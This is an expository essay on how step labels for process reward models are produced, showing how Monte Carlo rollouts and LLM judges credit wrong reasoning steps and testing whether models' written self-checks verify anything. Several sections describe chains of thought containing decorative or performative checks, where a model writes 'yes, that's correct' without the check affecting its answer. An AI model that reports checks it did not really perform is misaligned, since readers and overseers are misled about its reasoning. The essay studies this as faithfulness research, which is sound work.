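# Checking that later reasoning steps depend on the steps they are taken to verify

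## When does a later step count as evidence for an earlier one?

A chain of thought is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. On a mathematics problem, it reads much like a worked solution, with one intermediate result leading to the next. People who want to check the reasoning divide this text into steps, often by a crude rule. For example, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split each solution at every blank line. A step's continuation is everything the model writes after it.

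A step label records whether one step is correct. Labelers usually stop at the first wrong step because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes, it is ambiguous what it would mean for a step after a mistake to be correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which labels solutions to hard physics questions, defines the first wrong step as the earliest one that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Under this definition, trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

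Developers train process reward models on step labels. Such a model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole. Developers use the step scores to choose the best of several candidate solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources of labels into human annotation, automatic labeling and mixtures of the two. Human annotation gives the most faithful labels but is expensive, which is why researchers have put so much effort into two automatic methods.

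Monte Carlo labeling replaces the annotator with sampling. In the widely copied version from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a model writes eight rollouts, each continuing from the step to a final answer, and the labeler compares those answers with the known correct one. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and acknowledged that this definition introduces some noise. According to *SCAN* (2025), a process reward model trained on such labels learns to estimate the completing model's chance of success from that point, not whether the step is correct.

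The other method uses an LLM judge, a language model that reads the solution and marks the steps. Zhang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model check every step of 860,000 solutions. Judges commonly see the whole solution, and their instructions differ on how to treat a mistake that the solution later corrects. Under the prompt in *OPV* (2025), the judge counts such a step as correct if the revision is accurate. Under the prompt in *InT* (2026), the judge likewise passes over errors that later steps correct or dispute, but these would be marked as errors under Yeadon and colleagues' definition. Some disagreements between labelers therefore reflect only different conventions. Below, "right" and "wrong" describe the step as written, regardless of what comes after it.

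### Evidence as a ratio

Monte Carlo labeling grades a step entirely by what comes after it, and a judge with the full solution in view does so in part. Whether that is reasonable depends on a comparison between two probabilities:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{step right})}{P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{step wrong})}$$

The underlying principle is the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states as follows: evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if it was more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. A long, careful continuation that ends at the right answer may be very probable if the step is right, but if it was just as probable with the step wrong, the ratio is 1 and the continuation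 is no evidence about the step. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio, so a labeler that starts at 9 to 1 in favor of a step should still be at 9 to 1 after reading a continuation that made no use of it.

False confirmation is the mistake of counting such a continuation in the step's favor.

Take a small problem. A shop receives 12 boxes of 7 pens and 5 boxes of 9 pens, and 30 of the pens are faulty. How many are good? The right working is 84 + 45 = 129, then 129 − 30 = 99. Now suppose that step 1 of a chain of thought contains a slip, 12 × 7 = 82. The model might go on in any of these ways:

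| Type of continuation | Text after "12 × 7 = 82" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the wrong value | 82 + 45 = 127, and 127 − 30 = 97 | 97 |
| Silent repair | 84 + 45 = 129, and 129 − 30 = 99 | 99 |
| Open repair | 12 × 7 is 84, not 82; so 84 + 45 = 129, and 129 − 30 = 99 | 99 |
| Repeats "82" but computes with 84 | Adding the 82 pens to the other 45 gives 129, and 129 − 30 = 99 | 99 |

A Monte Carlo labeler uses only the last column, so it counts three of these four rollouts in favor of a wrong step. Only the remaining rollout, which it counts against the step, relied on that step.

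The distinction between open and silent repair comes from Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. They altered a number in a correct solution, let the model continue, and called a recovery faithful if the model identified the error in its text and unfaithful otherwise. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, similarly sort continuations into error propagation, silent bypass and self-correction. Both teams planted the errors themselves, and it is less clear how often models silently repair their own errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports searching unedited output for such repairs and finding only cases where the model had probably seen the question in training.

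The last row of the table is a difficult case for anyone who looks for dependence in the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) separates the dependence that a chain of thought expresses from the dependence that the model's behavior reveals. The first is which earlier steps a later step needs for its justification, and the second is how much the earlier steps change what the model writes next. The sum in the last row depends on 82 according to the text, but not in the model's behavior, since 82 + 45 would have given 127.

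A correct final answer is stronger evidence for step 1 when the model is more likely to use the value stated there. Suppose the model carries that value forward with probability *u*, otherwise recomputes it, and makes no other mistakes. It always reaches 99 if step 1 is correct, and does so with probability 1 − *u* if the stated value is 82. A correct answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *u*) in favor of step 1 being correct. The ratio is 10 if the model carries values forward nine times in ten, 2 if it does so half the time, and 1 if it never does.

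Jia and Mu's experiments give an idea of realistic values. They took questions that the small open model Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly, corrupted one step, and had the model continue from there. On grade-school mathematics, only 3.9% of the continuations followed the error to a wrong answer. The other 96.1% reached the right answer, so the ratio is at most 1.04. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9% followed the error, so the ratio is at most about 1.7. A model's own mistakes may behave differently from these planted errors, because whatever led the model to make a mistake may well lead it to make the same one again. Still, on easy problems, a right final answer seems to carry almost no information about whether a step in the middle was correct.

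Hard labels discard some of the little evidence that rollouts provide. Suppose that rollouts are independent and succeed 90% of the time from a right step and 30% of the time from a wrong one. A single successful rollout then has a likelihood ratio of 3. But the hard label records only whether at least one of eight rollouts succeeded, which is practically certain from a right step and has a probability of 1 − 0.7⁸, about 94%, from a wrong one. A positive label therefore has a ratio of only 1.06. If exactly one of the eight succeeds, the hard label still marks the step as correct, even though that outcome has a ratio of 3 × (1/7)⁷, roughly 1 to 275,000, which is overwhelming evidence against the step.

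The denominator is hard to calculate because "the step is wrong" covers several hypotheses. Step 1 could have read 82, 74 or 185, and each of these has its own probability of leading to the continuation. Yee and colleagues raised numbers by either 1 or 101, and all three models they tested recovered more often from the larger errors. A correct final answer is therefore weaker evidence against a large error than against a small one, contrary to what one might expect. Since a ratio calculated for one wrong value does not apply to the others, the denominator should average over the mistakes the model is likely to make.

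### Using a result and testing it

People say that a later step "depends on" an earlier one in two senses that are easy to run together.

In the first sense, dependence of use, the later step takes the earlier result as an input. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) defines a step as depending on another "if it uses that step's conclusion as a premise". *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, defining a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps from which one can verify it, so that removing any member leaves the step unverifiable. The line 82 + 45 = 127 depends on step 1 in this sense. If we replace 82 with 84, a model that is using the value will write 129.

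In the second sense, the outcome of a check depends on the earlier step. A check has dependence of verdict if it would have reported a failure had the step been wrong. This is close to the severity requirement of the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2025) holds that data that agree with a claim are evidence for it only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it false if it were false.

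A check's verdict can depend on an earlier step even if the check doesn't use that step. Suppose step 1 gives 12 × 7 as 82, and someone works out 70 + 14 = 84 without looking at step 1, then compares the results. Correcting step 1 to 84 would change the verdict from a mismatch to a match but leave the recomputation unchanged. Recomputing independently helps because a checker who starts from the earlier result can inherit its errors. The same problem arises in hospitals. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses performed over 90% of the required double-checks on medication, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the checks, information from the first nurse had primed the second, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse work from the original order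 and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards.

However, an independent recomputation tests an earlier step only if a mismatch would have shown up somewhere. The silent repair in the pens example is an independent recomputation, since the model arrived at 84 without using 82. But the model either didn't compare the two values or didn't report doing so. It would have written the same later lines if step 1 had been right, so a reader can't tell from them whether it was.

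The same arithmetic applies here. If a check reports a failure for a fraction *r* of wrong steps and a fraction *f* of right ones, the likelihood ratio in favor of a step that passes is (1 − *f*)/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the ratio is 9.5. With both at 5%, it is 1, so a pass is no evidence for the step, however much text the check has produced. Mayo criticizes relying on likelihood ratios alone, because a ratio computed from the data in hand doesn't account for how the method would have behaved on other data, including any picking of favorable results. This objection has less force when the data are the check's verdict, pass or fail, because *r* and *f* are the error rates that Mayo wants to see.

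Some checks have both kinds of dependence. For example, substituting a final answer back into the original equation uses the answer as an input and fails if the answer is wrong. Under the annotator instructions in *Thought Anchors* (2025), this is simply one sentence depending on another. That label correctly records that the check uses the answer, but it doesn't distinguish the check from an ordinary calculation that uses the value without testing it.

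An open repair is evidence against the step it corrects. A model that writes "84, not 82" has checked step 1 and reported an error, so a labeler that counts the rollout as a success for that step is misreading it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an LLM judge to find rollouts that explicitly correct the step. The labeler then treats these as failures for that step, even though they end at the right answer. In the pens example, this rule would stop the open repair from counting as a success. The silent repair would still count as one, and the continuation that repeats "82" probably would too, because neither contains an explicit correction.

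### Why dependence does not establish correctness

A continuation that really uses a step isn't trustworthy for that reason alone. The one ending at 97 uses step 1 faithfully, but step 1 is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call a line such as 82 + 45 = 127 an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in itself but rests on a false premise. Other definitions do not make this distinction. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it, so the 127 is wrong by that standard. Under either definition the addition is correct, and a reader who checks only whether each line follows from the one before will find no error after step 1.

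Smooth use therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 as well, if nothing else is known. A model that always builds on what it has written will carry 84 and 82 forward in the same way. Use becomes informative when an error carried forward would conflict with something known, such as the final answer or a fact in the problem. The formula 1/(1 − *u*) relied on the known answer of 99 as well as on use.

An earlier step can be wrong even when a later step uses it and the final answer matches the known one. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an illustrative case in which a seller buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The chain of thought computes 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to the wrong 10 and arrives at the correct profit of $15. Real solutions also combine right answers with wrong steps. Among the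 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected from three frontier models, 154 reached the correct answer, and 24 of those contained a reasoning error.

A lack of dependence also doesn't count against a step. If step 1 had correctly given 84 and the model had then recalculated 12 × 7 without using that result, step 1 would still have been right. A continuation that did not rely on a step is no basis for labeling the step either right or wrong, so the label needs better evidence from elsewhere.

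Researchers have three main ways to test whether a later step relied on an earlier one. String matching searches the later text for the earlier result and treats a reappearance of "82", for example, as a sign of use. A value edit changes the result, for instance from 82 to 86, lets the model continue, and checks whether the later numbers change accordingly. Ablation deletes the earlier step, or cuts the chain short, and compares the model's new output with its original output.

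## Why do automatic labelers credit steps that the continuation ignored or repaired?

The usual automatic labelers don't run these tests. Monte Carlo labeling uses only final answers. An LLM judge reads the text, so it could distinguish a continuation that used the step from one that bypassed it, but it may miss the error or be instructed to excuse it.

### How a rollout becomes a label

The soft and hard labels can be written as formulas. Let $a^*$ be the known answer, and suppose that a language model, the completer, writes $K$ rollouts from step $t$, with rollout $k$ ending in an answer $a_k$. Then

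$$\text{soft}_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*], \qquad \text{hard}_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{soft}_t > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Zhang and colleagues drop everything after the first step with a hard label of 0. Every step before that point goes into the training data as correct.

Wang and colleagues introduced this procedure in *Math-Shepherd* to avoid paying annotators. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to value a board position by playing games out from it. This suits games, where a good position is one that tends to lead to wins. A reasoning step, however, can be false and still leave a capable model with a good chance of reaching the answer.

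Wang and colleagues' method did well on two measures, both of which count only final answers. Using the resulting process reward model as the reward in reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. A reward model trained on the automatic labels was also better than one trained on PRM800K, a human-labeled dataset, at picking the best of many candidate solutions to competition problems. Wang and colleagues attributed this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a different model, GPT-4.

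They also labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four rollouts per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but accuracy fell as they added rollouts. They suspected the fall came from false positives, meaning wrong steps marked as right.

### The false-label rate

A short calculation shows why more rollouts can hurt. Let $q$ be the chance that one rollout from a wrong step reaches the right answer, whether through open repair, silent repair or an error that makes no difference to the answer. The hard label is 0 only if all $K$ rollouts fail. If they are independent, this has probability $(1-q)^K$, so a wrong step is labeled correct with probability

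$$1-(1-q)^K$$

| Chance *q* that one rollout recovers | 1 rollout | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

For any *q* above zero, the rate approaches 100% as the number of rollouts grows. With enough rollouts, a hard label records only whether recovery is possible. Soft labels avoid this problem, but extra rollouts only bring them closer to *q*, and the label for a wrong step should be 0.

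The formula applies to a single step, and using the average *q* for a whole dataset overestimates the share of wrong steps that are mislabeled. Suppose that half of all wrong steps are never repaired and the other half are repaired 20% of the time. The average *q* is 10%, which gives a mislabeling rate of 57% for eight rollouts, but the actual rate is 42%.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of rollouts that must succeed for a step to be credited, in stages from 1/8 to 7/8, their process reward models got worse, probably because rollouts from right steps also fail. The hard label credits a step if at least one of *K* rollouts succeeds. If each rollout from a right step succeeds with probability *p*, the label wrongly rejects that step with probability $(1-p)^K$. On a hard problem with *p* at 20%, that is 17% with eight rollouts and 3% with sixteen, and a stricter threshold would reject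 many more right steps. No threshold can separate a right step on a problem that the completer finishes three times in ten from a wrong step that it repairs three times in ten, because both have the same success rate.

Labelers still use the lenient rule. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a dataset of 3.17 million steps from visual reasoning problems, labeled with sixteen rollouts each. Only 3.57% of the steps have a negative label. Most of the steps may well be right, so this low share doesn't prove that the labeler missed many errors, but one experiment suggests that the weakest positive labels hurt training. Li and colleagues trained models on different quarters of the data. One quarter consisted of the solutions with the lowest success rates, and another favored solutions that mixed positive and negative labels. The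 two had similar shares of negative labels (12.6% and 11.0%), but the mixed quarter, whose steps had higher success rates, produced the better model. Li and colleagues argue that steps with very few successes are often wrong ones that a rollout happened to correct.

### Stronger completers

A better completer fails less often when it starts from a correct step, which improves the labels, but it also repairs more wrong steps, which then get credit. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the problems. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that larger completers gave better labels. Their models were weak by later standards and probably failed often from correct steps, so the labels had a lot of room to improve.

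Xie and colleagues found no such trend with newer models. They compared hard labels from seven completers in the Qwen2.5 family with human labels from PRM800K. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The best F1 score, 0.698, came from a math model with 1.5 billion parameters, while a general-purpose model with 32 billion reached only 0.549. Some of this difference reflects specialized training, but among the general-purpose models, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised F1 only from 0.521 to 0.549.

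Familiarity with the questions may have the same two effects. Wang and colleagues got markedly worse labels when they removed the test questions from the completer's training data, and concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance. Learning them makes a rollout from a right step more likely to succeed, but a model that has memorized the answer can also reach it from a wrong step, without using the step.

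### Marks that come too early or too late

Finding where Monte Carlo labels go wrong requires solutions whose errors are already known. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to math problems and had experts mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. *SCAN* reports running Monte Carlo labeling on these solutions, with four open models as completers and eight rollouts per step. The predicted error is the first step from which no rollout succeeds.

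*SCAN* classifies the noise by where this predicted error falls. In underestimation, the predicted error comes too early because the completer could not finish the solution even from a correct step. In overestimation, it comes too late or never because the completer still recovered from the real error. The overall noise ratio was 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the completer and 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B.

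The two errors occur on different problems. *SCAN* defines a completer's self-confidence on a question as the share of its own fresh attempts that reach the right answer, estimated from sixteen attempts. Underestimation was concentrated on questions with low self-confidence. Overestimation was concentrated on questions with high self-confidence for the Qwen model, but was spread more evenly for the weaker Llama model. This fits the idea that a strong completer can recover from almost any wrong step on an easy problem. Labels on high-confidence questions were still cleaner overall, so a strong completer makes fewer labeling errors on easy problems, but most of the errors it does make credit wrong steps.

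When the completer did mark an error on these questions, the mark usually fell slightly after the real error. *SCAN* attributes this to accumulating mistakes, since the completer can repair one but eventually fails as more follow. Even a mark that is only two steps late harms the training data, because the real error and the step after it are labeled correct.

When a labeler marks an error late, the solution still contains a negative label. A solution that reaches the right answer despite an error may contain none. *SCAN* identifies this as a type of noise that Monte Carlo estimation cannot handle effectively. To save compute, its pipeline runs no rollouts on solutions that reach the right answer, and it treats every step as correct in those on high-confidence questions.

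### What the labels do to a verifier

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, of the share $a$ of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first wrong step and the share $b$ of correct solutions that it passes. Both missed errors and false alarms therefore lower the score. The average below covers four problem sets, of which GSM8K is the easiest and Omni-MATH, with olympiad-level problems, is the hardest.

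| Source of labels | Solutions | Average F1 | GSM8K: errors found / correct passed | Omni-MATH: errors found / correct passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 46.4% / 95.9% | 4.0% / 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 62.3% / 91.2% | 12.1% / 54.4% |
| LLM judge, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 44.0% / 99.0% | 22.3% / 95.4% |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 53.1% / 95.3% | 29.8% / 86.3% |

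Only the two middle rows are a controlled comparison, because they cover the same solutions. The human labels did best with less than a third of the data, but they cover different solutions. On GSM8K, however, Monte Carlo labels gave the highest F1, at 74.0 against 68.2 for the human labels and 60.9 for the judge's.

The gap between 40.1 and 46.5 does not measure false confirmation. On Omni-MATH, the Monte Carlo model rejected almost half of the correct solutions, which looks like an effect of underestimation. These false alarms have little direct effect on F1 there, since passing as many correct solutions as the judge-trained model did would have raised the score only from 19.8 to 21.5. Most of the difference comes from the flawed solutions. However, a model also fails on a flawed solution if it flags a correct step before the real error, and the Monte Carlo model probably does this often,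 given how many correct solutions it rejected.

The *Math-Shepherd* row is easier to interpret. That model passed 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and found 4.0% of the errors, so it was lenient. Its training problems were easier than the test problems, but so were those of the model trained on human-labeled solutions, which found 29.8% of the errors.

Developers who tested their verifiers only by having them pick the best of several solutions would have missed this. When Zhang and colleagues had each model choose among eight solutions, the ranking reversed. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels for the new data averaged 65.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human labels. The differences are small, and choosing the most common answer beat all three, at 66.2%. But this test rewards a verifier for giving a high score to a right answer reached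 by bad reasoning.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Such solutions are common. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a right final answer, Zheng and colleagues report that the following shares contained a wrong step:

| Problem set | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The 3.5% figure for GSM8K makes recovery look rarer than it is, because it is a share of correct answers rather than of flawed solutions. If a model answers 90% of the problems correctly, about 3 in every 100 solutions would be flawed but reach the right answer, and 10 would reach a wrong one. Roughly a quarter of all its flawed solutions would then still end at the right answer. Not all of these involve a repair, since Zheng and colleagues also count missing conditions and justifications as errors, and these may not change the answer.

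These solutions also allow a more direct test of what models learn from Monte Carlo labels. Zhang and colleagues measured how often different models found the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found 9.6% of the errors on MATH, 4.3% on OlympiadBench and 1.2% on Omni-MATH. The same base model trained on human labels found 50.0%, 31.7% and 28.2%. Over all 521 solutions, including seven from GSM8K, this works out to 19 errors found by the first model and 174 by the second.

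On MATH, the human-trained model did about as well on errors that ended in a right answer (50.0%) as on errors in general (48.0%). The *Math-Shepherd* model's rate was 18.9% on errors in general but only about half that, 9.6%, on errors that ended in a right answer. A process reward model scores a step from the text up to that point, so a later repair could not have affected its score. The model seems to have learned which errors a completer tends to recover from, and not to flag them.

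The ProcessBench solutions come from older models that did not produce long chains of thought. For newer models, *OPV* estimates the error rate in a widely used training set of solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528. The training set's makers had checked only the final answers. The *OPV* verifier flagged 53,700 of 674,000 math entries, and experts agreed with 88% of the flags in a sample of 50. That implies errors in at least 7.0% of the entries, since the verifier may have missed some.

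### Judges that forgive by instruction

A judge's label doesn't depend on whether a rollout succeeds, but the judge has to detect the error. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge in their comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on ProcessBench, it found the first wrong step in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions and 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Since judges and rollouts fail for different reasons, they then kept only the solutions where both identified the same step as the first error.

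Their prompt, at least, did not allow for later repairs. It told the judge to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph and stop at the first error. The *OPV* prompt, by contrast, has the judge accept a step if its last revision is accurate. A solution that tries several approaches passes if its conclusions are right and at least one approach is sound.

This rule makes sense for deciding whether the final solution is sound, as the prompt's own example of dismissing an extraneous root shows. To solve √(x + 2) = x, one squares both sides, gets x = 2 or x = −1, and then substitutes these values back to find that −1 doesn't work. A judge that stopped at "x = 2 or x = −1" would reject sound algebra, because it would mistake a normal list of candidates for the solutions. Long chains of thought are full of such provisional statements, along with abandoned attempts and recalculations, so *OPV*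 first has another model summarize the chain without the trial and error, and then verifies the summary.

The labels cause a problem when someone uses them to train a model that scores steps one at a time. In the pens example, the open repair "12 × 7 is 84, not 82" would make step 1 count as correct under the *OPV* rule. A verifier that reads the whole solution also reads the correction, but a process reward model that reads only as far as step 1 would get "12 × 7 = 82" with a positive label and no sign of the error. A successful rollout would have produced the same false label. Unlike the *OPV* rule, Xie and colleagues' relabeling counts an open repair against the step.

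Silent repairs are harder to classify. The *OPV* prompt uses the phrase "reflection or revision", but it is unclear whether writing 84 in place of an earlier 82, without comment, counts as a revision, so two judges could follow the prompt faithfully and disagree. Human annotators may not avoid this problem either. Those who labeled solutions for *OPV* were instructed to tolerate a flawed step before the first definite error if two or three sentences could fix it.

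One fix would be to give each step two labels, one for whether it is true as written and one for whether the final version of the solution still relies on it. The *OPV* rule combines them into one. But the second label requires the judge to work out which earlier results the later steps used, and a confident recheck can make that harder to see.

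## Do the checks that models write into their own reasoning test anything?

Reasoning models often write "let me double-check" after a result and "yes, that's correct" a few lines later. To a labeler this looks like an independent check of the earlier step. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, give an example in which a model counts the ways to shelve 3 math books and 5 English books if the books of each subject must stay together. The model writes that it will double-check and starts by treating the two subjects as two blocks. It then returns to an earlier approach and writes "6 × 6 × 120 = 4320. Yes, that's correct." But two blocks can stand in only 2 orders, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The 4,320 includes arrangements that split up the English books.

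A model can write "I checked this" whether or not it tests anything. A labeler that takes the phrase as evidence of a test, as we usually do when a person writes it, assumes dependence of verdict, meaning that the check would have reported a failure if the step had been wrong. LLM judges seem to be vulnerable to this mistake. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that phrases that imitate reasoning significantly influence the verdicts of reasoning models acting as judges, and calls this "superficial reflection bias".

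### How often a written check changes something

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) counted how often models change their answer after reaching one. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. A language model then marked every line that contained a candidate answer, which requires knowing what quantity the question asks for but not how to find it. Human evaluators accepted 94% of the 426 candidates extracted from a sample of 100 rollouts. A rule-based program marked each candidate as right or wrong. Kang and colleagues define a reflection as the text between two successive candidates.

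Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer stayed right or a wrong answer stayed the same. Corrective reflections, which turn a wrong answer into a right one, made up less than 2% in most cases. The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens but raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three models with 32 billion parameters. About 87% of their rollouts contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average.

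These shares may make the checks look worse than they are, because most first answers are right. Suppose 80 of 100 rollouts start with a right answer and four reflections follow in each. A perfect checker would correct each of the 20 wrong answers in the first reflection after it and confirm the answer in every other reflection. Only 20 of its 400 reflections, or 5%, would be corrective. The models in the study also reflected more on the easier problems, where they had fewer errors to correct.

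The share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs is more informative. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, quote a result from Kang and colleagues that allows a rough estimate. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. First answers were therefore wrong 19.1% of the time, and reflection repaired, on balance, 3.8 of those 19.1 percentage points, or about a fifth. If right answers almost always survive reflection and four-fifths of wrong ones do too, then survival has a likelihood ratio of about 1.25 in favor of the answer being right. The real ratio is probably somewhat higher, because the model sometimes replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one.

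Long and colleagues studied rechecks of intermediate results, which are closer to what step labels describe. They had GPT-5 find the reflective steps in rollouts from four models and separate "rethinks", which change the strategy, from "rechecks", which verify an earlier result. GPT-5 judged that about 85–95% of the rechecks had not revealed a mistake. In a separate pool of 10,000 rechecks, mostly from older competition problems, the model had found or corrected an error in about 30%, so the rate seems to vary a lot with the material or the labeling procedure.

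Long and colleagues also tried to stop the rechecks. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of one, they inserted a sentence to tell the model that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models tested, so at least some of the rechecks were useful. In another version, they suppressed a recheck only if similar ones in the pool had rarely found errors. Two of the models then did about half a point better than with no intervention, and the third did 0.9 points worse. A developer who wants shorter outputs can evidently drop many rechecks with little loss of accuracy. But this doesn't show whether those rechecks would have caught an error, because even a sound check doesn't improve accuracy when the step is right.

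### Whether the answer depends on the check

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the answer. They cut the chain of thought after a given step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability that the model gave to its original final answer, $y^*$. They then repeated this after changing the numbers in the step by random amounts between 1 and 3 in either direction, or deleting the step if it contained no numbers.

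They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Let $S_1$ be the probability of $y^*$ with the step intact and $S_0$ the probability with the step altered. The "true-thinking score" is the average size of the two effects:

$$\text{TTS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\big|S_1-S_0\big|_{\text{context intact}} + \big|S_1-S_0\big|_{\text{context altered}}\Big)$$

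The first term asks whether the answer needs the step when everything before it is in order. The second asks whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. A check that repeats a calculation may well score low on the first and high on the second. Suppose that the chain in the pens example includes a correct recalculation of the total, with these invented probabilities for the answer 99:

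| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Altered | 55% | 15% | 40 points |

The score is then 0.205. Anyone who altered only the check would have concluded that it did almost nothing.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano verified a trigonometric identity it had just derived. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

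A low score shows that the answer didn't depend on the text of the check, but the check may still be able to reveal an error. In another of their examples, a model works out the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and recalculates with √2 ≈ 1.41421356, which gives 4.1421356. Every step of this recalculation scores below 0.005. Yet the arithmetic is sound, and if the model had first written 4.242, the two values would have disagreed. However, the recalculation starts from 10√2 − 10, so it could not have caught a mistake in deriving that expression.

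In the steering experiment, Zhao and colleagues selected cases where the model gave a wrong answer even though a correct check followed the errors planted in earlier steps. While the model processed the check, they shifted its hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token, along a "TrueThinking" direction. This direction is the average difference between the hidden states of steps with very high scores and those of steps with a score of zero. At the most effective layer, the shift recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. The check had therefore contained the information the model needed, but the model had not used it.

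But some of that 51% may come from the disturbance itself. In a related test, which also counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one, random vectors of the same size succeeded in 21% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the problems. The TrueThinking direction did better for every model and set of problems, but sometimes only slightly.

### When the answer stays the same

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, draw a stronger conclusion from answers that don't change. They estimate a model's commitment to the right answer after each step by converting its hidden states into probabilities for the next word, a technique called the logit lens. They flag a step as "confabulated" if this commitment disagrees with what the text has stated so far and the probability of the right answer barely changes. In these cases, the model typically already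 favors the answer but hasn't written it yet.

Li and colleagues examined 1,704 flagged steps in 314 solutions. In 90.1% of the steps, the probability of the right answer changed by less than 0.001, and the model's favored answer never changed. They argue that genuine verification would have led to a revision in at least some solutions, and that such small changes therefore point to "vacuous continuation rather than active checking".

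This doesn't follow, for two reasons. First, the definition partly guarantees the result. A step counts as confabulated only if it moves the probability by less than 0.02, so a check that found an error and sharply changed the probability would not be among the 1,704.

The second reason would apply even without that selection. The logit lens gave the right answer an average probability of 0.851 across these steps. A sound check should leave a right answer unchanged, as would an empty check. If sound checks never raise false alarms, either kind would produce no revisions in 314 solutions, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The lack of revisions would be evidence of empty checking only if many of the answers had been wrong.

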